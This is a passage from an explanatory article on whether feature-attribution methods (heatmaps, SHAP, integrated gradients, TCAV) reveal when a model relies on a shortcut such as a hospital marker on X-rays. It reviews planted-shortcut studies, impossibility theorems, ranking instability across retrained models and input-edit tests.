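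The researchers used hand X-rays to estimate the stage of bone development, knee X-rays to grade arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted one of three cues in a single class of each dataset: a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, the cue marked children who had not reached puberty.

To verify reliance, the researchers defined a spurious score. They took images that lacked the cue and that the model did not assign to the cue's class, added the cue, and measured the share that the model then assigned to that class. For example, if adding the tag to 400 such X-rays makes the model classify 360 of them as "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. The study counted a model as relying on a cue if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if its scores were below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

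Then came three questions about the heatmaps, each answered by comparing pairs of maps:

- **Known cue:** Does the heatmap of a model that relies on the cue match an ideal map that marks only the cue? A high similarity is good.
- **Unknown cue:** On images without the cue, do the heatmaps of a reliant model look like those of a clean model? A high similarity is bad, because nothing would alert an auditor who had only such images.
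- **False alarm:** On images with the cue, do the heatmaps of a clean model look like those of a reliant model, or like the ideal map? A high similarity is bad here too.

The researchers measured similarity with the structural similarity index, where 1 means identical. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The results for the hand X-rays were as follows.

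| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known tag: reliant model and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| False alarm: clean model and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Unknown tag: reliant and clean models | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Known blur: reliant model and ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

When the X-ray contained the tag and the model used it, all four methods assigned the tag substantial attribution. But they also assigned it some when the model did not use it. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of clean models matched the ideal map for the tag slightly better (0.76) than those of models that relied on it (0.71). Someone who saw the tag highlighted could not have told whether the model relied on it.

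Guided backpropagation had the best score for known tags and the worst for false alarms, so it would have ranked first if only successes had been counted. Its tendency to trace outlines would explain both results.

Some of the false alarms may be accurate attributions. The spurious score counts only changes in the predicted class, but a clean model might become slightly less confident when a tag appears, and a heatmap that assigned the tag some attribution would then be faithful. The ideal map may also omit features the model uses, because a model that nearly always follows the tag may still use the bones of the hand.

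The results for the unknown tag are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps do not reveal the problem, but for three of the four methods the similarity between the two models' maps was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on their own scale, so the maps did differ. However, an auditor without a clean copy of the model could not use that difference, and any two networks trained from different random starting points may also produce somewhat different maps.

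This part of the test also assumes that the auditor never sees an image with the cue, which is realistic only if the cue is rare. About a fifth of the horse pictures in Lapuschkin and colleagues' study had the source tag, so a random sample of ten would have an 89 per cent chance of including at least one tagged picture. If only 2 per cent had the tag, the chance would be 18 per cent. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a shortcut that nobody had suspected partly because they looked at many heatmaps of pictures that contained it.

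When the shortcut was a blur, the heatmaps barely matched the blurred area, even though the models relied on it. The size of the mismatch is uncertain, because another table in the paper's appendix gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The study also tested two other kinds of explanation, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user supplies as a set of example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, and gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When they supplied only medical concepts, such as the wrist, its results for reliant and clean models were statistically indistinguishable. Influence functions rank the training images that most affected a prediction. They ranked tagged training images highly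 only when the auditor started from a tagged test image.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

Similarity scores do not show whether a person would notice anything wrong, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants assessed dog breed classifiers and rated how likely they were to recommend each for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts, but not the others. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, as a control, only the model's predictions. The median ratings were as follows.

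| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the people who were warned and saw TCAV scores rejected the models that used shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools are ineffective in practice. A median rating of 3 is not enough for a hospital that needs to stop a defective model.

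The heatmaps were still of some use. Among people who had no warning, those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3 out of 5, while those who saw only predictions gave it 4. Both groups rated the clean model 4. The maps seem to have made people doubt the right model without convincing them to reject it. These medians are a crude measure, though, and one result in the table makes little sense: people who had a warning but no explanation preferred the shortcut model to the clean one. Radiologists looking at X-rays might also do better or worse than this group did with pictures of dogs.

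Adebayo and colleagues draw narrow advice from their results. Heatmaps can help confirm reliance on a visible cue the auditor already suspects, provided the images contain the cue and the heatmap explains the class the cue points to. For the pneumonia model, this means computing maps for the "pneumonia" score on X-rays from the hospital with many cases. Even then, the auditor needs a clean model for comparison because of the false alarms.

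### Information that people cannot see

In a reply published the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) asked whether heatmaps contain any information about a shortcut, even if people cannot see it. They replaced the human reader with a classifier that receives a heatmap and predicts whether it came from a model that relies on a shortcut.

For each planted cue, they trained 100 reliant models and 100 clean ones on simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score, so a score of 50 per cent is no better than chance. With integrated gradients, the scores on one set of shapes were 80 per cent for a small square, 83 per cent for a stripe and 72 per cent for noise over the whole image.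 On a second set, of three-dimensional shapes, all the scores were between 98 and 100 per cent.

Cardozo and colleagues also found a fault in the earlier measures. Artificial heatmaps of pure noise, which reveal nothing about a model, scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, compared with 1.000 for perfect heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues had found similarities below 0.005 between natural images, so the index evidently varies greatly with the kind of picture, and a fixed scale of "weak" and "high" is unsafe.

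The classifier learned from models that relied on the same cue it later had to detect, so the reply does not show that heatmaps can expose an unknown shortcut, although the paper's subtitle suggests that some explanations may. To copy this method, a hospital would have to train dozens of models that use the marker, which it would do only if it already suspected the marker. A fairer test would train the classifier on models that rely on squares or stripes and then apply it to models that rely on something else.

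It is also unclear what the classifier was detecting. On pictures that lacked the cue and belonged to other classes, perfect heatmaps would be the same for both kinds of model, and the classifier did no better than guessing when given such heatmaps. When given real heatmaps of these pictures, it was right 59 to 69 per cent of the time on the first set of shapes and at least 98 per cent on the second. On these pictures it must have used something other than attribution to the cue, perhaps a general difference between networks trained on altered and unaltered data.

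### Making the cue the only way to succeed

Zhou and colleagues change the labels instead. For each image in a two-class task, they keep the original label with probability r and flip it otherwise. They then apply the cue according to the new label. With r = 0.5, the new labels are random, so the original content of the image cannot help predict them. Any network that reaches 95 per cent accuracy on held-out images must be using the cue, because reaching that figure by luck on 200 images is practically impossible.

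The correct attribution then lies within a known area, which Zhou and colleagues call the joint effective region. It covers every place where a cue could appear, whichever class the image belongs to, because a network can also use the absence of a cue. Suppose that images of one class have a watermark at the top and images of the other have one at the bottom. A network could use only the top of the image and choose the second class whenever the watermark is missing there. For an image of the second class, attribution to the top edge would then be correct even though it contains no watermark.

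They measured the share of total credit that falls inside the region:

share = Σ |sᵢ| over the region / Σ |sᵢ| over the whole image

where sᵢ is the score of pixel i. It should be close to 1. A heatmap that scattered its credit at random would get a share equal to the region's share of the image.

The researchers trained 100 networks, each on images of two similar bird species with one of five changes: a watermark, blurring, noise, a colour shift or a change in brightness. Seventy per cent of the networks were more than 95 per cent accurate. None of the five attribution methods (gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently assigned nearly all the attribution to the changed region. SHAP did best, assigning an average of 69 per cent to the region when it covered 40 per cent of the image, but it worked much better for some changes than for others. The methods often detected the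 presence of a watermark better than its absence.

The researchers also followed the networks during training. As accuracy rises, a network must be relying more on the cue, so the cue's share of the attribution should rise too, but it clearly did so only for SHAP with watermarks. Making the cue more visible had no consistent effect, except that SHAP assigned more attribution to larger watermarks. No method was reliable on faint cues, where an auditor needs the most help.

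Even a faithful attribution may not give some of these cues a share of 1. To detect that one part of a photograph is unusually bright, a network may have to compare it with the rest of the photograph. The rest then acts as a suppressor, and a faithful attribution could give it some credit. Detecting a watermark requires less comparison, so the results for watermarks are the safest to interpret.

The method also allows weaker shortcuts. If r is above 0.5, the original content regains some value and the network can use both. Zhou and colleagues work out what Shapley values would then require, treating the cue and the original content as two players and accuracy as the payoff. For a network with perfect accuracy, they assume that the payoff is 0.5 with neither player, 1 with the cue alone, 1 with both, and at most r with the original content alone. Averaging over the two orders of arrival gives

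cue: at least ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − r)] = ½ × (1.5 − r)
original content: at most ½ × [(r − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = ½ × (r − 0.5)

The two values add up to ½, so the cue's share of the total is at least 1.5 − r, which is 70 per cent when r = 0.8. For watermarks, the share SHAP assigned to the cue fell as r rose, as expected, while the share the gradient assigned followed the predicted range only for images with the watermark. For the other cues, even SHAP did not show the trend.

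Zhou and colleagues ran a similar experiment on text to test attention weights. They gave beer reviews random labels, then replaced every article ("a", "an" or "the") with "the" in reviews labelled positive and with "a" in those labelled negative. The network was over 97 per cent accurate, so it must have used the articles. These made up 7.9 per cent of the words and, in the first run, received 8.6 per cent of the attention.

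### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies use a wider range of tests, although not all of them plant shortcuts. In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reported results for nine attribution methods on artificial images, time series and tables. Their images are silhouettes of cartoon birds. They define the true importance of a part, such as a wing or a beak, as the change in the model's output when they remove it. The training data included birds with missing parts, so removing a part does not create an off-distribution input.

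One measure was the overlap between each attribution and the true importance, with 1 as a perfect match. On the silhouettes, the best methods scored only 0.38, with a standard deviation of 0.43, and LIME came last with 0.29. On another measure, which rewards a method for ranking important pixels above randomly chosen ones, LIME came first with 0.93 and most of the others were close to the 0.5 expected by chance. For time series, the best method was RISE, which averages the model's outputs over many random masks. It scored 0.52 on overlap, while KernelSHAP scored 0.007.

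For tables, the plain gradient scored 0.98 and the next best method 0.78. But a feature's true importance is defined as the change in output when the feature drops by one of 100 small steps, which is nearly the definition of a gradient. The silhouettes raise a similar problem, because removing one part at a time is occlusion, and a correct Shapley value can differ from the result. The low scores therefore partly reflect different definitions of importance, as well as failures to describe the model.

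*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, October 2026) tests its method on image classifiers with planted shortcuts of varying strength. The method finds the part of an image that shows a concept, such as eyeglasses, hides it, and records how much the output changes. The researchers added a coloured block to between 0 and 100 per cent of the training images, with a different colour for each class, and trained a separate classifier for each of 11 rates. The more often the block appeared in training, the further accuracy fell on images without it.

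As a classifier depends more on the block, it should depend less on real features. Tokas and colleagues therefore checked whether the average credit for real features fell as the accuracy gap grew. A correlation of 1 would mean that the fall in credit tracked the growth in the gap perfectly. Their own method reached 0.85 on photographs of faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes. TCAV's correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, respectively. Three versions of a rival method, which trains a simpler model to imitate the classifier, ranged from −0.84 to 0.71.

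This test is useful because it includes partial reliance, but it did not require any method to find the block. The block was not on the list of concepts, so an auditor would have seen only that eyeglasses, hair and the other concepts mattered less than before, and only by comparing the classifier with other versions of it. An auditor with a single model might still suspect, from low scores for every listed concept, that the list omits something important.

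Another test uses irrelevant images instead of planted cues. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) paired questions with the right image, an unrelated image or a black one, and looked for signals that a vision-language model should not answer. They rejected Grad-CAM and attention maps as stand-alone signals. A heatmap can highlight part of an image even when the image has nothing to do with the question, so a highlighted area on an X-ray does not guarantee that the X-ray contains relevant evidence. Even their purpose-built score for how well an image fits a question did no better than chance when the unrelated image was another chest X-ray.

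Heatmaps of the training data may help find cues that nobody suspects. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) measures how similarly a test image and a training image would change the network's parameters if it trained on each of them, then computes which pixels of the training image that similarity depends on. This shows an auditor which parts of which training images contributed to a prediction. Bacha and George report that the method revealed shortcuts based on small patches that ordinary heatmaps missed. It needs the training data and access to the network's parameters, and someone still has to recognise the patch as a shortcut.

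### From planted to natural shortcuts

Passing a test with planted cues is most informative if natural shortcuts resemble those cues. Some do, such as the source tag on the horse pictures and the metal tokens on the X-rays, which are small, visible objects in a corner, much like the "MGH" tag.

Other shortcuts have no particular location. A scanner may produce slightly darker images, or a hospital may use a different contrast setting. The blur is the closest planted equivalent, and heatmaps located it worst of all the cues. When a cue is spread over the whole X-ray, even a faithful heatmap would highlight the lungs along with everything else, and a radiologist could easily take that as a sign that the model was relying on the lungs.

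A model's natural reliance on a cue can also be weak. Adebayo and colleagues kept only models that followed the cue almost always or almost never, and the main tests by Zhou and colleagues made the cue the only source of information. A pneumonia model might add 0.05 to the score of every patient from one hospital. Few predictions would cross the cut-off, so the model would probably count as clean under a spurious score, even though the effect could produce many false alarms among thousands of patients.

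Natural shortcuts overlap with other cues, and this is the hardest difference to reproduce in a planted one. Researchers tie a planted cue only to the label, whereas the use of a portable scanner is correlated with severe illness, particular wards, lines and tubes on the chest, and a certain style of clinical note. A model may use a little of each, and attribution methods would then divide the credit differently even if they all worked as intended. Even with only one cue and one block of other content, Zhou and colleagues could give only a range for the correct answer when r was above 0.5.

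None of these studies measures how well a method's results on planted shortcuts predict its results on natural ones. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues advise using synthetic tests to complement evaluation on real data. Failures probably carry over to natural shortcuts better than successes do, because a method that finds a strong, visible and isolated cue can still miss a faint one mixed with real evidence. If a method misses the strong cue when the model certainly uses it, there is little reason to trust it with the faint one.

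### A trial run before the audit

Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before any real audit, developers train models that are certain to use known features and check whether the planned attribution methods highlight them. For the pneumonia model, the hospitals could plant a symbol in their own X-rays and train several networks of the same design on them, along with several on X-rays without the symbol. They would then add the symbol to the test images for both groups of networks and show the heatmaps to radiologists who did not know which networks had been trained with it.

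Suppose the radiologists suspect the symbol in 90 of 100 networks that rely on it, and in 40 of 100 that do not. Suppose also that, before seeing any heatmap, the hospitals put the chance that their real model relies on its marker at 30 per cent. If the radiologists then suspect the marker from the real model's heatmaps, the chance rises to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.49

The hospitals would have good reason to test the marker directly, but they could not yet report that the model relies on it. If only 5 in 100 clean networks had aroused suspicion, the same heatmaps would have raised the chance that the model relies on the marker to 89 per cent.

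If the radiologists see nothing suspicious, the chance that the model relies on the marker falls from 30 to about 7 per cent. This assumes that the real marker is about as easy to see as the planted symbol and that the model relies on it about as strongly. The result does not apply to differences in contrast between scanners, which the hospitals would have to plant and test separately. If the radiologists missed the planted contrast difference in most of the networks that used it, ordinary-looking heatmaps from the real model would be little evidence that it ignores contrast.

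## What attribution scores provably cannot establish

Two mathematical results show that attribution scores leave some questions about a model open, even without sampling error and with a well-chosen baseline. One concerns how a model responds to small changes in a patient's data, and the other how features rank after a developer retrains the model.

### One feature and four models

Suppose a model f has a single feature x, which equals 1 for the patient and 0 at the baseline. SHAP and integrated gradients divide the difference between the two outputs among the features, so the score for x must be f(1) − f(0).

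The four models below all return 0 at the baseline. One has a straight-line graph, and the other three have graphs made of two straight segments that meet at x = 0.5.

| Model | x = 0 | x = 0.5 | x = 0.9 | x = 1 | x = 1.1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Peak | 0 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Valley | 0 | −5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

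The plateau model gets a score of 5, although small changes around the patient's value don't affect its output. Raising x by 0.1 raises the valley model's output by 1, yet its score is 0. A score of 5 alone cannot distinguish the plateau model from the peak model, in which raising x lowers the output.

All four scores are correct as comparisons with the baseline and are misleading only if read as descriptions of how the model responds near the patient.

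### The theorem and its proof

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the same problem affects every attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the model's output for the patient minus its average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score its own function would get as a model by itself.

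SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME do not.

The theorem concerns a user who sees only the scores and has to choose between two hypotheses about the model, such as "small changes in this feature do nothing" and "small changes in this feature matter". Specificity is the probability that the user chooses "do nothing" when that is true. Sensitivity is the probability that the user chooses "matter" when that is true. Both are worst-case figures, so a rule that works for a thousand models and fails for one gets the figure for the one. The result is

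sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½, and always answering "matter" gives 1 + 0, so both total 1. No rule based only on the scores can guarantee a higher total.

The constant and valley models are enough to prove this for one feature. Suppose the user answers "matter" with probability p when the score is 0. The user is right about the valley model with probability p and about the constant model with probability 1 − p. Sensitivity is therefore at most p, and specificity is at most 1 − p.

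Bilodeau and colleagues show that, in general, a model can behave in any way near the patient and still receive any score. They fix the function near the patient's value, then change it farther from that value until its average over the baseline produces the score they want. Linearity extends the argument to many features. If a model is a sum of such functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

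The proof assumes that the feature can take a range of values and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood. It also assumes a class of models rich enough to include functions like those in the table, which moderately sized neural networks can represent. The proof covers SHAP with independent filling. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for correlated filling but leave it to future work.

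One application they consider is advising a loan applicant whether to raise or lower some figure. Another is checking whether a prediction is sensitive to the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray. A zero score for the hospital marker would not guarantee that small changes to it leave the pneumonia score unchanged.

They also cite work on cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival comparison. The theorem doesn't strictly cover that case, because a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't, and the proof needs features with more than a few possible values. The inference is still unsafe, because a criterion's effects can cancel out. Suppose there are two criteria, and adding the first raises the result by 1 if the second is absent and lowers it by 1 if the second is present. The first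 criterion's Shapley value is 0 because it is the average of those two effects.

### Tests on trained networks

A theorem about all possible models might not matter for the models that training produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They used five tabular datasets (on wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of shellfish) and three datasets of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and took 20 test examples.

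They asked whether raising a feature gives a higher output, on average, than lowering it, and whether the output varies unusually much as the feature moves, compared with a sample of other such changes. To find the right answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction and ran the network on 20 altered copies of the input. For each question, they then tried 40 cut-offs on the attribution score and recorded how often the resulting answers were right.

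| Methods | Tabular data | Images |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP and integrated gradients | Close to guessing in almost all tests | Close to guessing |
| Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME | Much better than guessing in some tests, no better in others | Close to guessing |

Integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline that set every feature to its average than with one that set every feature to its minimum, though it was often close to guessing with either.

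Both questions are about small changes, which suits gradients. A question about replacing a feature with its baseline value would have suited SHAP better. In the image tests, each feature was a single pixel, and altering one pixel rarely changes a network's output much, so those results are weak evidence about attributions for larger patches or for a whole hospital marker. The tabular results are stronger evidence, because the columns are the features a user would ask about.

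### Are misleading models rare?

The theorem considers only the worst model, so it doesn't show how often attributions mislead users. If SHAP misled users about one network in a million, its guaranteed sensitivity and specificity would be no better than if it misled them about half. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that uncountably many pairs of models have the same attribution and different behaviour, but an uncountable set can still have probability zero, so this doesn't show that such pairs are common.

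Their average-case result is a better answer. They consider models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For a patient with x = 1, they prove that a complete and linear attribution differs in sign from the slope in more than a quarter of these models. This is a separate finding because the theorem's worst-case argument doesn't apply to such a simple class.

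If n = 2 and the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the score is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. When a = 1, the score is −0.64, although raising x raises the output. The signs disagree when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which is the case for 31 per cent of models. Always answering that the slope is negative, without using the scores, would also be wrong 31 per cent of the time.

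However, the result depends heavily on the baseline. The proof requires baseline values that average zero, but the formal statement omits this condition. If the baseline is always 0.8, the score becomes 0.36a − 0.2 and has the wrong sign for only about 2 per cent of models. The score is a much better guide to the slope when the baseline is close to the patient's value, at least for these simple curves.

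*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) adds to a series of worked cases in which SHAP scores mislead, including a regression model built so that its scores match those of an earlier misleading example. Constructed cases like these show that SHAP scores can mislead, but not how often they do.

The objection is right that the theorem gives no error rate, so it does not prove that SHAP scores are usually wrong. But an auditor has one particular model and cannot tell from its scores whether they are misleading. The tests on trained networks also suggest that misleading scores are common for questions about small changes. Even if they were rare, whoever controls a model could deliberately make its attributions misleading, as *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) notes in its review of earlier work.

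### What the theorem leaves standing

For a linear model, the scores are enough to determine the effect of changing a feature by any amount, because dividing a feature's score by its distance from the baseline gives its weight.

Gradients also remain useful for very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient-based test can be right every time if the changes are small enough, whereas SHAP and integrated gradients offer no such guarantee at any size. But how small the changes must be depends on the model, and the proof doesn't give a single size that is safe for every model.

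Günther and colleagues work out what else a user would have to know for an explanation to be informative, meaning that it rules out some pattern of predictions, on a random sample of inputs, that the prediction alone leaves possible. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, because a function's slope can change immediately away from the input being explained. Limiting the function's steepness doesn't help, but gradients become informative if there is also a limit on how quickly the slope can change.

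Suppose the slope of a model's output is 8 at x = 1 and can change by at most 10 for each unit of x. Between x = 1 and x = 1.1 the slope stays between 7 and 9, so raising x by 0.1 raises the output by 0.75 to 0.85. Without that limit, the output at x = 1.1 could be anything, even with a slope of 8 at x = 1.

Günther and colleagues find a similar pattern for SHAP and decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. A patient's SHAP scores depend on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the patient. A tree of unlimited depth can give any predictions on a finite sample without changing those quantities, so the scores rule nothing out. A tree that asks at most K questions per prediction can return at most 2ᴷ different values, and for such trees SHAP scores are informative. This means only that the scores rule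 out some pattern of predictions, which may not answer an auditor's question.

*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) replies more directly to the impossibility theorem by proving that SHAP can settle every hypothesis about a class of models exactly when those models contain no interactions between features. This is consistent with the one-feature example, where the score failed even though no interaction is possible, because Enouen and Liu treat a feature's Shapley value as a function of the input, not as a single number. The valley model's scores at 0.9, 1 and 1.1 are −1, 0 and 1, and the slope is clear from all three but not from the middle score alone. Even so, Günther and colleagues show that no finite number of explanations is enough if the model can be arbitrarily complex, because it can still do anything between the inputs the user has checked.

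Enouen and Liu suggest checking whether SHAP can be trusted by training a generalised additive model, a sum of one-feature functions, on the same data. If this model matches the original model's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, they consider SHAP generally trustworthy for that dataset. If it falls well short, as it did in their test on photographs of birds, they advise caution.

A failed check is more informative than a passed one. Matching accuracy is weak evidence because two equally accurate models can work differently. Matching predictions is better evidence, but the two models might still diverge on inputs outside the data. Enouen and Liu's theorems also imply that an additive model can have interactions, in their sense, when its features are correlated.

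The most general alternative is to run the model on altered inputs and look at what happens. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that with n random runs, a user can avoid all false alarms and detect an effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the range over which the feature moves, ε is the smallest change in output worth detecting, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a detection probability of 92 per cent. This formula assumes that the model's strongest response lies well inside the range. If it lies at the very edge, the effect occupies half as much of the range, and the user needs 11 runs to pass 90 per cent.

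The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features can vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, the same settings require about 22,000 runs, or about 22 million if the strongest response is in a corner of the range. These figures are for searching every combination of small changes. The claim about the hospital marker involves a single change, so testing it takes only one extra run per X-ray.

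### Rankings that change with retraining

The theorem above concerns a single model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) examines what happens to a feature ranking when a developer retrains the model. The paper mistakenly describes the 2022 theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, when the theorem is about methods that have both.

They consider three requirements for a ranking:

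- **Faithful:** it never reverses the order of a model's own attribution scores.
- **Stable:** it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete:** it places one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties. This has nothing to do with scores adding up to a total.

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if equally good models order two features differently. Models A and B are the simplest example, since independent filling gives all the credit to the first copy of the label for Model A and to the second copy for Model B. A complete ranking must put one copy above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models. Ranking the first copy higher reverses Model B's scores, and ranking the second higher reverses Model A's, so neither ranking is faithful to both models.

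A developer can avoid the conflict by giving up stability, completeness or faithfulness. Each model can have its own ranking, which is unstable. The ranking can report a tie, which is incomplete. Or it can list the first copy first by convention, which is unfaithful to Model B. Correlated filling produces a tie, since it gives both copies half the credit in both models.

*The Attribution Impossibility* formally defines "faithful" more strictly than I did above. It requires the ranking to follow every difference in a model's scores, so a tie would be unfaithful to both Model A and Model B. Under that definition, faithfulness and stability conflict even if completeness isn't required, so the three-way choice makes sense only under the weaker definition.

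"Faithful" here also means agreement with the attribution scores, which are assumed to be accurate. If the scores misrepresent the model, a ranking can be faithful in this sense and still be wrong about what the model uses.

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to see how often rankings change in practice. They trained 20 tree-based models on each, changing only the random seed, and ranked the features by average absolute SHAP score. In 52 of the datasets (68 per cent), at least one pair of correlated features swapped order in more than a tenth of the models. Among datasets with 20 or more features the figure was 93 per cent, partly because more features mean more pairs that could swap.

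In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of the size of cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98 and swapped places in the attribution ranking in 48 per cent of comparisons between models. Some of the instability came from the testing procedure. Of the 435 pairs of features, 162 were unstable when each model had its own split of training and test data, and 102 were unstable when all models used the same split.

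A ranking becomes unstable only when the features are similarly important as well as correlated. In records of 32,581 loans, the applicant's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions, and the order remained stable.

For an auditor, the main limitation is that the result does not apply to one finished model. Nothing is wrong with model A's ranking, which puts the first copy above the second, and recomputing it gives the same answer. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also argue that an audit for discrimination can be a coin flip, because two auditors may reach opposite conclusions about models trained on the same data with different seeds. Those two models may actually differ in how much they rely on a sensitive feature, in which case both auditors could be right, and the mistake would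 be to apply either conclusion to the other model.

### A disclosure for unstable rankings

Caraker and colleagues propose standard wording for reports that rank correlated features. The report lists the correlated features, the threshold used to group them, and the estimated rate at which their order changes when the model is retrained. It also states that readers should treat these features as interchangeable and that the ranking between groups is stable. Caraker and colleagues also recommend reporting each group's total share of the attribution, which tends to change less than the shares of the individual features in the group.

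Suppose a hospital's model uses two closely related blood tests, and their order by attribution reverses in 9 of 25 retrained models. The disclosure might read: "These two tests have a correlation of 0.9 and together receive 40 per cent of the attribution. Their order reversed in 9 of 25 retrained models, so neither should be called the main factor."

This would stop a doctor from concluding that one test is medically more important because it ranked first in a single model. But calling the tests interchangeable can be wrong for the model in use. If that model works like Model A, an error in the first test will change its predictions and an error in the second will not. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over many retrained models, but this has the same drawback. If half of those models work like Model A and half like Model B, the average gives each test half the credit,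 which describes neither model.

The proposed test of stability is also too lenient. It divides the average difference between two features' scores by the standard error of that average, and counts the order as stable if the result, Z, is above 1.96. With enough models, even a small average difference passes. If Z is 1.96 with 25 models, the paper's formula implies that about 35 per cent of models reverse the order. Reporting the reversal rate, between groups as well as within them, would avoid the problem.

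Estimating that rate requires the training data and the means to retrain the model, which a hospital that bought its model may not have. Caraker and colleagues offer a quicker screen that needs only one tree-based model and compares how often the model uses each feature. On the breast cancer data, 46 of the 49 pairs it flagged were unstable, but it found only 27 per cent of all unstable pairs. A hospital therefore has good reason to ask the developer for retrained models if the screen flags a pair, but little reassurance if it doesn't.

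## Confirming a suspected driver by changing the input

When a heatmap highlights the hospital marker, the auditor may suspect that the pneumonia model relies on it. To test this, the auditor changes the marker, runs the model again and checks whether the score moves. The test is worth running because Bilodeau and colleagues proved that models with the same attribution scores can respond quite differently to the same change.

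### Testing one cue

A test of one suspected cue has six steps:

1. Name the cue precisely enough for another person to find it in every input.
2. Change the cue and leave everything else alone.
3. Keep the result realistic, because a model may react to an off-distribution input rather than to the change in the cue.
4. Make a control change of equal size that should have no effect if the hypothesis is right.
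5. Repeat both changes over a population chosen in advance.
6. Report the size of the effect with its margin of error.

To test the marker, the auditor could take X-rays of healthy patients at the hospital with the fewest cases and replace the marker with one from the hospital with the most. As a control, the auditor could paste in a marker from another X-ray taken at the patient's own hospital. Both edits replace the same rectangle and leave the same seams, but only the first changes which hospital the marker indicates. If the scores rise equally after both, the model is reacting to the pasting.

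Zhao, Yue and Wang (2026), in *Task-Conditional Faithfulness Auditing of Multimodal LLMs for Grid Diagnosis*, call this kind of control a sham edit. They also run positive controls to check that removing a source of information changes the output on tasks that need it. Without that check, finding no effect might only mean that the edit did not work.

The claim about the marker set a threshold of five percentage points for the rise in healthy patients flagged, and the whole 95 per cent confidence interval had to lie above it. Suppose again that the model flags 40 of 1,000 healthy patients with the original markers and 110 with the swapped ones. Every patient appears in both counts, so the uncertainty depends on how many decisions switched. If the swap caused the model to flag 78 new patients and to stop flagging 8 others, the standard error of the seven-point rise is

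√(78 + 8 − 70²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.009

and the interval runs from 5.2 to 8.8 points, so the claim holds. An auditor who treated the counts as coming from two separate groups of patients would get an interval of 4.7 to 9.3 points and could not support the claim with the same data.

Because several X-rays of one patient are not independent evidence, Lotfinia and colleagues resample whole patients 1,000 times and report the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the results.

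### Real examples in which the cue misleads

A quicker screen can show whether hundreds of careful edits are worth making. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) look for unedited examples in which the cue points to the wrong label, then compare how often the model gives that label when the cue is present and when it is absent.

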